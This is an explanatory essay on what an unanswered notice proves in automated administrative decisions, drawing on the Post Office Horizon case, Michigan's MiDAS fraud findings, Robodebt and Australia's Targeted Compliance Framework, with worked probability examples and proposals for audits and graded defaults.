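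Every four or five weeks, a sub-postmaster had to complete a Branch Trading Statement. Horizon had no option to dispute a shortfall. Someone who could not or would not pay at once could "settle centrally", but only by first choosing "accept now". The Post Office told the court that it then took disputed amounts out of the branch account. Fraser found that the Post Office had left them in and treated them as debts.

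A sub-postmaster could dispute a shortfall only by telephoning a helpline, and the statement did not record the call. A statement with £3,000 in dispute therefore looked the same as one the sub-postmaster agreed with. Mrs Stubbs, one of the claimants, had called many times about her shortfall, thinking she was disputing it, before the helpline asked whether she wanted to report it as "a dispute".

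The Post Office relied on the rule that agents who handle other people's money are bound by the accounts they submit unless they can prove a mistake. Fraser refused to apply the rule to any period in which a sub-postmaster had called the helpline about a problem. Horizon did not give sub-postmasters the information they needed to find the cause of a shortfall, so they could not prove a mistake.

The ruling leaves open what a statement proves when a sub-postmaster did not call. Some who did not call may have accepted the figure, but some claimants had paid shortfalls out of their own pockets while believing that their accounts were in order, so even payment was poor evidence of agreement. The figures were not reliable enough to make up for that weak evidence. LexisNexis' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) reports that, in the final judgment, the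 court found numerous issues with Horizon and ruled for the sub-postmasters.

### How much an organisation can infer

A short calculation shows what silence is worth as evidence. Let q be the share of decisions that are wrong. Let s₁ be the chance that a person stays silent when the decision is wrong, and s₂ the chance when it is right. The chance that an unanswered decision is wrong is then

q·s₁ / (q·s₁ + (1 − q)·s₂)

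The top of the fraction is the share of all decisions that are both wrong and unanswered, and the bottom is the share that are unanswered.

Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong, so q is 0.20. If objecting is hard, 85% of the people it has wronged might stay silent, along with 98% of the others. If objecting is easy, perhaps only 20% of the wronged people stay silent. Suppose also, for the table, that the office reverses every wrong decision it reviews and no correct ones.

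| Out of 1,000 decisions | Objecting is hard (s₁ = 0.85) | Objecting is easy (s₁ = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and unanswered | 170 | 40 |
| Right and unanswered | 784 | 784 |
| Chance that an unanswered decision is wrong | 18% | 5% |
| Objections | 46 | 176 |
| Overturn rate | 65% | 91% |

Silence is informative only where people with a good objection would probably have made it. Before the deadline, the office could have estimated a 20% chance of error in any one case. Silence lowers that estimate to 5% if objecting is easy but only to 18% if objecting is hard, and in the second case the office has learned almost nothing by waiting.

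If s₁ and s₂ are equal, they cancel out and the chance of error stays at q. This is roughly what happened with the "accept now" button. Sub-postmasters had to press it whether or not they agreed, so pressing it revealed nothing about the shortfall.

Silence can even be evidence that a decision is wrong. Suppose an office has an old address for a woman, wrongly decides from it that she lives with her former partner, and sends the notice there. The old address has caused both the wrong decision and the missing reply. If errors like this one raise s₁, the share of people with wrong decisions who stay silent, to 0.95, while 80% of people with correct decisions stay silent, then silence raises the chance that a decision is wrong from 20% to 23%.

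The last row of the table shows that overturn rates can mislead. The office makes equally good decisions in both columns, but its overturn rate is much higher when objecting is easy, because more of the people it has wronged come forward. A manager could lower the rate by making it harder to object.

### Few appeals and many reversals

Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance for people covered by Medicare, the US public programme mainly for people over 65. The plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully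 or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

That comes to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, insurers were wrong in anywhere from 9% of denials, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98%, if every unappealed denial was wrong. But a reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked documents that the insurer needed. The figures also don't show how many of the denials involved software.

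The 80.7% figure can't be applied to the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed, because appealed cases are not a random sample. Patients are more likely to appeal if the treatment is expensive, their doctor has staff who know the appeals process, or the insurer has made an obvious mistake. If people mostly appeal when they expect to win, the unappealed denials contain a smaller share of errors than the appealed ones, but if the choice depends mainly on who has help, the two shares may be much closer.

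One trend suggests that many unappealed denials could have been reversed. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and more than eight in ten appeals succeeded every year. If the strongest cases had all been in the first 7.5%, the additional appeals should have succeeded noticeably less often. But the mix of treatments and the insurers' rules also changed over those years, so this is only weak evidence.

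A low appeal rate is not by itself evidence of many hidden errors. Patients of Kaiser, an insurer that runs its own hospitals, appealed against only 1.6% of denials and won 51% of their appeals, the lowest success rate among the large insurers. In the traditional public programme, which requires authorization for far fewer services, people appealed against 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of their appeals. For some medical equipment, they appealed against only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of their appeals. In these figures, the appeal rate is not enough to work out the success rate, let alone the error rate among unappealed denials.

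### Ten days to answer in Michigan

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency automatically drew a conclusion from claimants' silence. From October 2013 to August 2015, software called MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what employers and benefit claimants had reported, and sent the claimants questionnaires. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, claimants who had chosen to deal with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If no reply came in time, the agency's rules required it to find that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled it.

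The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. A claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, and if the claimant still didn't pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

A consulting firm had advised the agency to tell claimants that the questionnaire was about fraud and not to let them think that answering was voluntary. The old form had warned that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one did not. Claimants also received two confusing notices of the finding, which had the same title and form number but different contents. Neither explained why the agency thought they had acted intentionally.

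Claimants who replied could still be found to have committed fraud, because some of the form's multiple-choice answers led to that finding even if the claimant also indicated that the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS had no means of determining intent. Having an employee make the decision did not help much, because employees had to follow the same rules.

The court record describes five claimants, and the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes another, Teddy Broe. The table lists the claimants' own reasons.

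| Claimant | Why there was no reply | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Patti Jo Cahoo | She was unaware of a form in her online account, which she had little reason to read after her benefits ended | The agency issued a new decision |
| Kristen Mendyk | The forms went to an address she had left | She admitted fraud in a settlement |
| Khadija Cole | No email or form reached her | She admitted fraud in a settlement |
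| Michelle Davison | The form went to an address she thinks she had left | She won a late appeal |
| Hyon Pak | He had answered three forms and took two more for duplicates | The agency reversed its findings |
| Teddy Broe | The agency's messages went to an online account he no longer used | The agency reversed its finding and returned his money |

Some of the people accused of fraud could have done more to keep up with the agency's messages. Cahoo had agreed to check her account and admitted deleting the agency's emails, and Mendyk knew that she had to keep her address up to date. Davison's memory of when she moved was vague, and somebody opened Pak's online account on the day the agency posted its findings there. But being careless with messages is not the same as committing fraud. The agency also had evidence that some of its letters were not arriving. The post office returned one notice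 addressed to Davison and several addressed to Mendyk, and the agency never sent the questionnaire again after Davison gave it a new address.

MiDAS could also treat a person who had replied as if he hadn't. Grant Bauserman protested in time through the agency's website, but the hearing office sent his case back to the agency without a hearing. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015. When it finally looked at the information he had sent, it found that he had been entitled to his benefits and had hidden nothing.

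WCMU's *State Supreme Court to hear case involving thousands of Michigan residents* (2018), by a public broadcaster, reports that an internal review found 93% of the fraud accusations to be false. But the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed about 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year. The two reviews probably covered different batches. Neither review covered people who had not replied separately, so neither gives an error rate for them.

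Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a free advice service for unemployed workers, gave a third estimate in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*. He said that in his experience over 90% of the people accused were innocent, and that judges dismissed almost every case he had seen. His estimate is close to the 93%, but people who seek out a lawyer are a selected group, like the patients who appeal.

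The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency said that staff were reviewing about 50,000 cases affecting about 40,000 people. The Michigan Supreme Court decided in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state. However, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled for individual supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

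A state court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2023. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Deadline is Monday to return forms in lawsuit against UIA* (2024), claimants had to return a signed form by 19 August 2024 or risk losing their share. Some of these people could therefore lose money a second time because they did not answer a letter.

### Averaged income in Australia

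The same consulting firm had recommended a method the Michigan agency called income spreading. If the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible information about earnings, the agency would divide a total evenly across the weeks. In Khadija Cole's case, it decided that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. Some people do earn the same amount every week, but the method would have produced the same figure if she had earned everything in one week.

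Australia used this kind of arithmetic on a much larger scale in a programme now known as Robodebt. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran in several versions until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. Officials compared the income people had reported while on benefits with tax records, and wrote to those whose figures did not match. If someone did not reply with payslips or other evidence, the agency spread the income in the tax record evenly over the employment period given by the employer, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from the result.

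Suppose Dan, a café worker, earned A$26,000 between July and December and then lost his job. From January to June he received benefits and truthfully reported no earnings. His employer's tax return listed him as working the whole year. Averaging spreads his A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so Dan appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. He could correct the error with his payslips. If he never saw the letter, or if the café had closed and he had kept no payslips, the false figure would remain uncorrected.

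The agency therefore used silence differently from Michigan's. It used an average in place of the evidence Dan had failed to send, without having to assume that he agreed or was guilty. But his silence did not make the average more accurate.

The people who most needed protection often had the most difficulty replying. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that disadvantage, disability or distress kept some people from responding. Officials were supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but they applied the markers for identifying these people inconsistently, and the markers often lapsed. The centres also say that an appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected the use of averaging, yet the scheme continued. A successful appeal helped the person who brought it, but the method still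 applied to everyone who had stayed silent.

*Accountability and justice*, an advocacy paper, estimates that the Robodebt programme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, says that the government persisted with the programme even though it had been heavily criticised by the end of 2016. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 it reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

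The Robodebt Royal Commission called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in the preface to its final report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). According to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act.

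### Silence in law

The law is usually reluctant to treat silence as consent. Recital 32 of the GDPR, which explains what the law means by consent, excludes silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. It deals with permission to use personal data, so it does not settle whether someone has accepted a decision about a benefit or a loan. But if failing to reply can't show agreement to receive a marketing email, it is hard to see why it should show agreement to a penalty.

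Contract law starts from a similar rule, that one person cannot turn another's silence into acceptance just by announcing that it will count as acceptance. In *Felthouse v Bindley*, an English case from 1862, a man offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider the horse his if he heard nothing more. The nephew did not reply. The court found there was no contract, even though it believed the nephew had privately meant to sell.

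The exceptions are mostly cases where the silent person has done something that gives the silence a meaning. Two businesses may have agreed in advance that an order stands unless the supplier objects, or may have dealt with each other that way for years. Someone who lets a builder keep working, knowing the builder expects payment, may have to pay. None of this describes Patti Jo Cahoo, who had stopped receiving benefits almost a year before the agency posted its form.

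Silence can also have legal effects without counting as agreement. An appeal period ends after 30 days, and a court may rule against a defendant who never turns up. Rules like these exist because disputes have to end. A person who loses the chance to object under them may still have had something to object to. Michigan's rule went further by treating a missed 10-day deadline as proof that the claimant had meant to deceive.

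### People who really are ineligible

Some people who don't reply have been claiming money they aren't entitled to, and they have an obvious reason to keep quiet. Mendyk and Cole both admitted fraud, but their admissions are not conclusive. Each woman made hers in a settlement while going through bankruptcy, and Mendyk maintained that she had reported the wrong wages by mistake. Still, it would be surprising if all the silent claimants in Michigan were innocent. HMRC could reasonably say the same of the parents who never answered its Child Benefit letters.

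The formula already accounts for this. In the first column of the earlier table, 784 of the 954 unanswered decisions are right. Even if everyone with a correct decision against them stayed silent, the chance that an unanswered decision is wrong would fall only from 17.8% to 17.5%, because nearly all guilty people in the table are silent already. That chance depends much more on whether innocent people reply.

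An agency may still have good grounds to act against someone who has not answered, but those grounds must come from other evidence. Suppose a data match is correct for about 60% of the people it flags, so q is 0.40. With the same rates of silence as in the first column, the chance of error falls only to 37% after the deadline. If the agency legally needs only to be more likely right than wrong, it could have acted before it sent the letter, and if it needs much stronger proof, the missing reply is not enough.

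Even when an agency is right that a silent claimant owes money, it could be wrong to call her a fraudster. Payroll records might show that she was overpaid, whether or not she replies. But they usually can't show that she intended it, and neither can a missed deadline.

### Checking the unanswered cases

An organisation can find out what silence means in its own process by taking a random sample of unanswered cases and investigating them properly. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, receives 460 objections and reverses 300 of those decisions. It draws 300 cases at random from the 9,540 that nobody answered, and its auditors find errors in 45. The estimated error rate is 15%. The margin, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

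1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 300) ≈ 0.04

or about 4 percentage points either way.

The agency can now estimate that between about 1,050 and 1,800 of its unanswered decisions were wrong, most likely 1,430. Adding the 300 reversals gives about 1,730 wrong decisions, or 17% of the total. By this estimate, about 83% of the people it wronged said nothing. The agency could not have calculated any of these numbers from its 65% overturn rate.

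The auditors need evidence from outside the file, because they would not notice that a clerk had mistyped Tomas's income if they only reread his loan file. To review a benefit decision, they could check payroll records, ask a former employer or visit the person. Someone who did not answer two letters may answer a telephone call.

Some cases will remain unclear even after that. If the auditors can't settle 30 of the 300, they should report those separately. The error rate in the sample would then be between 15% and 25%, depending on how many of the 30 were wrong. The 4-point margin does not cover this uncertainty. Counting the 30 as correct would repeat the assumption the audit was supposed to test.

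The sample also has to be random. Auditors who pick cases with complete files will miss people whose letters were returned undelivered, and those who start with complaints will miss people who never complained.

A sample of 300 is too small for some questions. If only 20 of the cases concern people with a recorded disability and 3 of those decisions are wrong, the error rate is again 15%, but the true rate for that group could be from about 3% to 38%. An agency that suspects its letters don't work for a particular group should draw a separate, larger sample of that group. Halving the margin of error for the whole caseload would take about 1,200 cases.

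Reviewing a random sample of silent claimants' cases is a lot of work, but much less than correcting the decisions afterwards. Michigan eventually had to review about 50,000 cases. Even if only the lower of its two reversal rates had applied to silent claimants, reviewing a random sample of 300 in the first few months would have revealed about 140 wrongful findings of fraud.

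## What should happen when nobody replies?

Ruth's council can learn from a random audit how many of its unanswered decisions were wrong, but the results may take months. The council still has to do something about her care on 11 June, the day after her deadline. Its default is to mark the case "accepted" and leave her at 15 hours a week, but it could have chosen a different one.

### Five defaults for one case

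| Default outcome | What happens to Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The decision stands | She gets 15 hours | A mistake lasts until someone happens to notice it |
| The present position continues | She keeps 24 hours for now | People who expect to lose gain by not replying |
| A person decides on the evidence held | A care manager reads her file before any cut | The file lacks whatever only Ruth knows |
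| The case goes to an independent reviewer | Someone outside the council reads the file | It costs more, and the file is the same |
| The council must support its claim or lose | She keeps 24 hours unless the records show that she needs less help | A lost document can decide the case |

Letting the decision stand is inexpensive and closes the case. It also gives the council little reason to improve its notices, because the council saves nine hours of care a week for each person who fails to understand one. If the current hours continue instead, a person who knows she no longer needs 24 hours benefits from not replying. That default therefore needs an end date, and the council has to decide what happens then.

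A care manager who looked at the evidence would probably get Ruth's case right, because the care log contradicts the nurse's first answer. An independent reviewer would see the same log and have less reason to defend the cut. Making the council prove its claim would help Ruth most if her file held little evidence. But if an office lost a form, this rule could give 24 hours to someone who plainly doesn't need them. It would also encourage organisations to collect more data about people.

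### Missed appointments in Australia

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) contains a version of nearly all five. It determines when unemployed people lose benefits for missing appointments, job searches and other compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework, and Services Australia pays the benefits. Most job seekers also have a provider, an outside company that sets their tasks, helps them find work and records their failures. A large, mostly automated computer system connects DEWR, Services Australia and the providers, according to *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the first of two investigations by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies.

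If a job seeker misses a task and the provider sees no valid reason, the provider can give them a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person can do the tasks. If it finds that they can, they enter the "Penalty Zone", where the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs them one week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third costs the whole benefit. A person who loses the benefit gets nothing for four weeks and then has to apply again.

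DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* sets out the current form of a separate rule for people who don't respond. After missing a task, a person has five business days to give a valid reason or resume the tasks. If she does neither, DEWR suspends the payment and tells her how to reconnect, for instance by contacting her provider. If she reconnects within four weeks of being told, she receives the suspended money in full; otherwise, she may lose the benefit.

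The system suspended payments to people in the Penalty Zone as soon as a provider recorded a failure, without giving them the five days. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) calls this unfair. Services Australia investigated 18,170 of these failures between April 2022 and July 2024 and, after talking to the job seeker, rejected 27% of them, or about 4,900. Of the rejected cases, 21% involved a medical condition that had prevented the person from complying, and another 21% involved a person who had been confused about what to do. In 7% there had been no failure, sometimes because nobody had properly notified the person.

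Illness and confusion also stop people from answering messages. The 27% figure does not include a separate rate for people Services Australia failed to reach, whose excuses may have been at least as good.

The Ombudsman recommended five days' grace for everyone. This should cost the government little, since a suspended person who reconnects in time gets the money back anyway. The extra cost would come from people who never reconnect or who later incur a penalty. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it. The department now describes the five days without mentioning an exception for the Penalty Zone.

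### What a second look can find

After five demerits, the job seeker's case is automatically referred from the provider to Services Australia for assessment, without the job seeker having to object. Services Australia isn't fully independent, since it helps run the same scheme. Even so, in 3,820 assessments between July and September 2024, it found 51% of the people incapable of meeting the requirements their providers had set, and their demerits went back to zero. If referral had depended on these people objecting, many would probably have entered the Penalty Zone.

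However, in about 60% of cases, the main reason for these findings was information the person had only just disclosed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that providers' notes were often "minimal and generic", and in the examples the investigators examined, the outcome depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves. A reviewer who had only the file would have missed much of what mattered. Independent review is therefore a good default for unanswered cases when the record is as full as Ruth's, but with a thinner record it is a poor substitute for talking to the person.

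When DEWR has too little data on some part of a provider's performance, it rates that part "moderate", which means that the provider meets expectations. A provider with bad results could therefore gain by supplying less evidence, whereas a job seeker who supplied nothing could lose her income under the same framework. The Ombudsman recommended the label "not assessed" instead, which would at least stop missing evidence from counting as a pass.

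### Unlawful cancellations after a change in the law

The best-documented failure in the TCF started with a change in the law, not with someone failing to reply. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who persistently failed to do the tasks and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

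Nobody changed the software, so when an official recorded that a person in the Penalty Zone had no reasonable excuse for a third failure, the system still cancelled the payment at once. The officials didn't consider the new question either. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. Of those people, 46% were First Nations, compared with about 16% of everyone using the employment service. Nearly a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or very poor literacy.

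DEWR saw the amendment as a way to bring the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and wrote that it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, it apparently accepted DEWR's assurance that nothing would change. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested it against the law.

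Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July, almost ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September, but thought it had enough information by March. DEWR also needed a default for when it was itself unsure. It kept cancelling, which put the risk on people living below the poverty line.

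Involving an official did not prevent any of this. The official answered one question about an excuse, and the software cancelled the payment based on that answer. If the default is supposed to be a human decision, the person deciding needs a real option to leave the payment alone.

In September 2024 DEWR discovered that its system also failed to follow the law for people who don't respond, and it paused those cancellations too. The fault dated from December 2020, when DEWR introduced the five days. DEWR later fixed the system to use the correct dates for the four-week period and send notices as intended, so the system had presumably been miscounting how long people had gone without replying and failing to send some of the notices they were supposed to answer.

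This fault may have affected many more people. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) puts the number of cancellations under "these rules" at more than 80,000 in one year before the pause. The figure comes from campaign groups, and some of those cancellations may have been lawful, but even a small share of 80,000 would exceed 985.

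### A graded sequence

An organisation doesn't have to choose a single default on the day after the deadline. It can start with steps that harm nobody and take the one that is hardest to undo only when the others have failed. For Ruth, the council could work to this timetable:

| When | What the council does |
|---|---|
| Before the notice | Compares the nurse's answers with the care log |
| 11 May | Sends the decision page |
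| 14 May | Asks the care worker who visits each morning whether Ruth has received it |
| 22 May | Telephones Ruth, then her daughter if Ruth has named her as a contact |
| 29 May | Has a care manager who did not approve the cut read the log and decide |
| 1 June | If the cut still looks right, reduces the hours but keeps the old care plan ready to restore |
| After 10 June | Reopens the case if Ruth gives a reason for replying late, or if new evidence appears |

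Agencies can remove some mistakes by checking the data they already hold, before anyone has to answer a letter. DEWR's desk reviews removed 17% to 19% of the failures recorded between July 2022 and July 2024, depending on the stage the job seeker had reached. HMRC's payroll check also removed mistakes for some parents before they had to reply. In Ruth's case, checking the log would probably have stopped the notice from going out.

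A short notice has to say why the organisation is writing, what the person must do and by when, and what will happen if they don't. DEWR's revised notices cover these points and explain how to ask for a review. Its earlier letters were much worse. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning people that their next failure could end their payment, although DEWR had paused those cancellations the previous July. People who lost their payment got a letter saying only that they had no reasonable excuse, with the right to a review in small print at the end.

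Confirming delivery matters because the time for answering should not start until the person could have known about the question. Suppose a job seeker gets a first message on day 1, and DEWR suspends her payment and sends the reconnection notice on day 8. Four weeks from that notice is day 36, but software that counted from the first message would cancel her benefit on day 29. If the reconnection notice never went out, the four weeks should not have started. A returned letter should also stop the count because, unlike an unanswered one, it gives the organisation evidence that the person doesn't know about the question, and Michigan's agency ignored such evidence.

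There is often another way to reach the person that takes little extra effort. Ruth's council already sends someone to her bedroom every morning. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework update* (2026), a fact sheet for job seekers, says providers must try to contact anyone who turns down a job so that the person can explain why. The second channel should be able to reach people the first one can't. An email about an unread message in an online account won't help somebody who has lost access to the internet.

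**The person who decides** should write down what evidence supports the decision apart from the missing reply.

**The hardest step to undo** should come last. A suspension with full back pay is easier to reverse than the loss of a week's payment, and much easier than a cancellation followed by four weeks without money and a new application. The TCF already had these levels of severity, but people in the Penalty Zone had their payments suspended before anyone asked for their reasons.

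The Australian evidence shows that desk checks and conversations find many mistakes. Because it comes from the running of a scheme, not an experiment, it doesn't show how many more people would reply to a clearer letter or a second message. An agency could find out by texting or phoning a random selection of the people it writes to, then comparing them with the rest on how many reply and how many decisions change.

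### Reopening a case late

Even a careful sequence will miss people, so the organisation needs a way to correct decisions after they are final. Whether that correction works depends heavily on whether people have to reply again, as DEWR's compensation for the 964 people shows.

DEWR started with its own records and paid people without waiting for them to claim. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people. Of these, 604 had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445, or close to four weeks of the basic payment for someone with a partner.

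The other 313 would get nothing unless they supplied more information, in some cases about events more than three years earlier. Only 54 did, or about one in six. DEWR had not told them in its first letter when the cancellation took place. The silence of the rest is poor evidence that they lost nothing, though that may be true of some, for instance because an official would lawfully have cancelled the payment anyway. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found it unfair to make people supply this information after an official error and a long delay.

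From October 2026, DEWR will write in batches to people in the much larger group who lost payments for failing to reconnect, choosing those its data suggest are most likely to be eligible. They will then have to apply, though anyone can apply without an invitation. Many of these people lost a benefit because they did not answer a message, and they could lose the compensation for the same reason. DEWR may not have the records to work out everyone's losses, but where the records show a wrongly cancelled payment, it could repay at least that amount without an application, as it did for the 604.

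### What waiting costs

Each week that a default cut is delayed, people who should lose care hours under the rules keep them, and other people may be waiting for that care. Suppose 100 cuts like Ruth's go unanswered and 18 of them are wrong, as in the earlier table for an office where objecting is hard. If the council lets all 100 people keep nine extra hours a week for four more weeks, it provides 3,600 hours of care. Of these, 648 go to people who should have them and 2,952 to people who should not.

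If the council does nothing else during the four weeks, it will still make the same 18 mistakes. Suppose it spends 15 minutes telephoning each person, or 25 hours in all, and the calls uncover half of the mistakes. Nine people then each keep nine hours a week until the next yearly assessment, a total of 4,212 hours. Half is only a guess, but the calls would be worth making even if they found far fewer mistakes. A delay is therefore worth much more when somebody uses it to look for mistakes, and a council without the staff to do that should keep it short.

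Delay also harms people who are right. A family waiting for a decision can't plan, and an office with thousands of open cases answers everyone more slowly. Evidence also becomes harder to give as time passes. Job seekers who had to describe losses from 2022 in 2025 had a harder task than they would have had at the time. A sensible compromise is to set a time limit for ordinary late objections but none for mistakes that the organisation's own records can prove.

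### Stakes and reversibility

A simple comparison shows when stopping a payment at the deadline makes sense. Let p be the chance that the person is not entitled to it, C the cost of continuing to pay someone who is not entitled, and H the harm of stopping the payment of someone who is. Stopping has the lower expected cost only if

(1 − p)·H < p·C, or H/C < p/(1 − p)

If silent job seekers had good excuses as often as the ones Services Australia investigated, p would be 0.73. Stopping a payment would then be justified only if a wrongful stop did less than 2.7 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. For a data match that is right 60% of the time, that limit falls to 1.5, and a missing reply barely changes it where objecting is hard.

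H varies from person to person, and no formula can supply it. The ordinary Australian payment was at most A$836.50 a fortnight when the Ombudsman first reported, while researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978. Someone with no savings may miss the rent within days, and back pay a month later won't reverse an eviction. A well-paid worker who loses a small family benefit may find a month's delay little more than a nuisance. C varies as well. An office can recover an overpayment from a later benefit, but may never recover it from someone who has left the country.

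When the stakes are low and the organisation can fully restore what it took away, such as a hidden post, the decision can stand if it is easy to reopen. If the decision affects a benefit that someone lives on, the payment should continue for a short, fixed period while staff check the records and try to reach the person. Someone should then decide on the evidence. Ruth's care is harder still, because nobody can give her back a morning when she could not get out of bed. In such cases, existing arrangements should continue until a reviewer outside the original team has looked at the file.

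An accusation of dishonesty should follow a stricter rule whatever the sum: the organisation has to prove it or drop it.

### The restart in October 2026

On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancellations for failing to reconnect and suspensions for refusing suitable work. That August, department head Simon Duggan had said in a statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, that the remaining penalties would stay paused until DEWR had put safeguards in place. The government has promised human involvement in key parts of the process, with discretion where the law requires it. DEWR expects the paused penalties to return in early 2027.

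DEWR's decision to resume cancellations before penalties is open to question. The penalties it is still holding back normally follow a conversation about the person's reasons, while cancellations can happen without any contact. On the evidence available, cancellations need a human decision at least as much. DEWR could answer that a suspended person can save her benefit with one call, whereas someone in the Penalty Zone can't undo a failure by getting in touch. That is a fair point if she receives the notice and someone answers her call.

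Neither is certain. The corrected system is new, and DEWR has still not finalised the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards that Parliament required in 2022. The draft went out for public consultation in September 2026. The Antipoverty Centre and its allies also doubt that DEWR and Services Australia can handle more calls. If the agencies don't log failed calls, a person who rings throughout the four weeks and never reaches anyone will look the same in the record as one who never rang.

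## Who can read the record for the affected person?

Ruth can learn from a letter or a phone call that the council is cutting her care, but she isn't well enough to read the 400-page record. Somebody else could read it for her, if they can get access to it and she can make sure that they argue the case she wants to make.

### Six possible readers

| Helper | What they need to see | Whom they answer to | Cost to Ruth | Where they fail |
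|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | The data sheet, with Ruth's permission | Ruth | Nothing | May not know the rules, or may want something Ruth doesn't |
| Caseworker or lawyer | The full record, with written authority | Ruth, and for lawyers a professional regulator | Nothing at some advice centres, otherwise a fee | There are too few of them |
| Ombudsman | The council's file | The law and parliament | Nothing | Slow, and has to be impartial |
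| Union or association | The records of many members | Its members | A subscription, if anything | May pass over a mistake that affects only Ruth |
| Court-appointed expert | Whatever the court orders | The court | Depends on the court | Arrives only once there is a court case |
| AI assistant | A copy that software can read | Nobody, beyond its maker's terms of use | Little or nothing | Misses some facts and invents others |

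A relative often knows things that no file contains. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* points out that software for deciding when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely has data about support at home. Ruth's daughter could quickly provide that information, though she might not know that Ruth's worst time of day matters under the rules.

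An ombudsman can take a long time to investigate a complaint. The public services ombudsman for Wales takes 53 weeks on average, according to Haines in *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints*. Ruth's council reassesses her every year, so the answer might come after a new assessment has replaced the one she complained about.

Courts can also appoint someone to help the judge instead of either side. In a case before Burton, a UK tribunal's own lawyers said their job was to do whatever the tribunal directed, and that they could help most by identifying documents it ought to disclose. An expert appointed on similar terms could examine a credit model that a lender keeps secret from Tomas, but would report to the court and might never ask Tomas what he earns.

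### A lawyer who can't report back

In some UK national security cases, the government shows its evidence to the judge in a closed hearing that excludes the person concerned and their lawyers. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represents the person's interests there. According to the official notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, one of the government's law officers appoints the special advocate, who is not responsible to the person they represent.

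The special advocate can talk to the person freely only before seeing the secret material. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission for any contact, so they have to take instructions before they know what to ask about.

In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), the House of Lords ruled on the cases of three men under control orders, which restricted the liberty of terrorism suspects without a criminal trial. Judges had relied on evidence the men could not see. The Lords held that, for a hearing to be fair, the person must get enough information about the allegations, often called the gist, to give the special advocate effective instructions. The government can withhold the details and sources. But the hearing is unfair if the government discloses only general assertions and its case depends decisively on secret material, however strong that material is.

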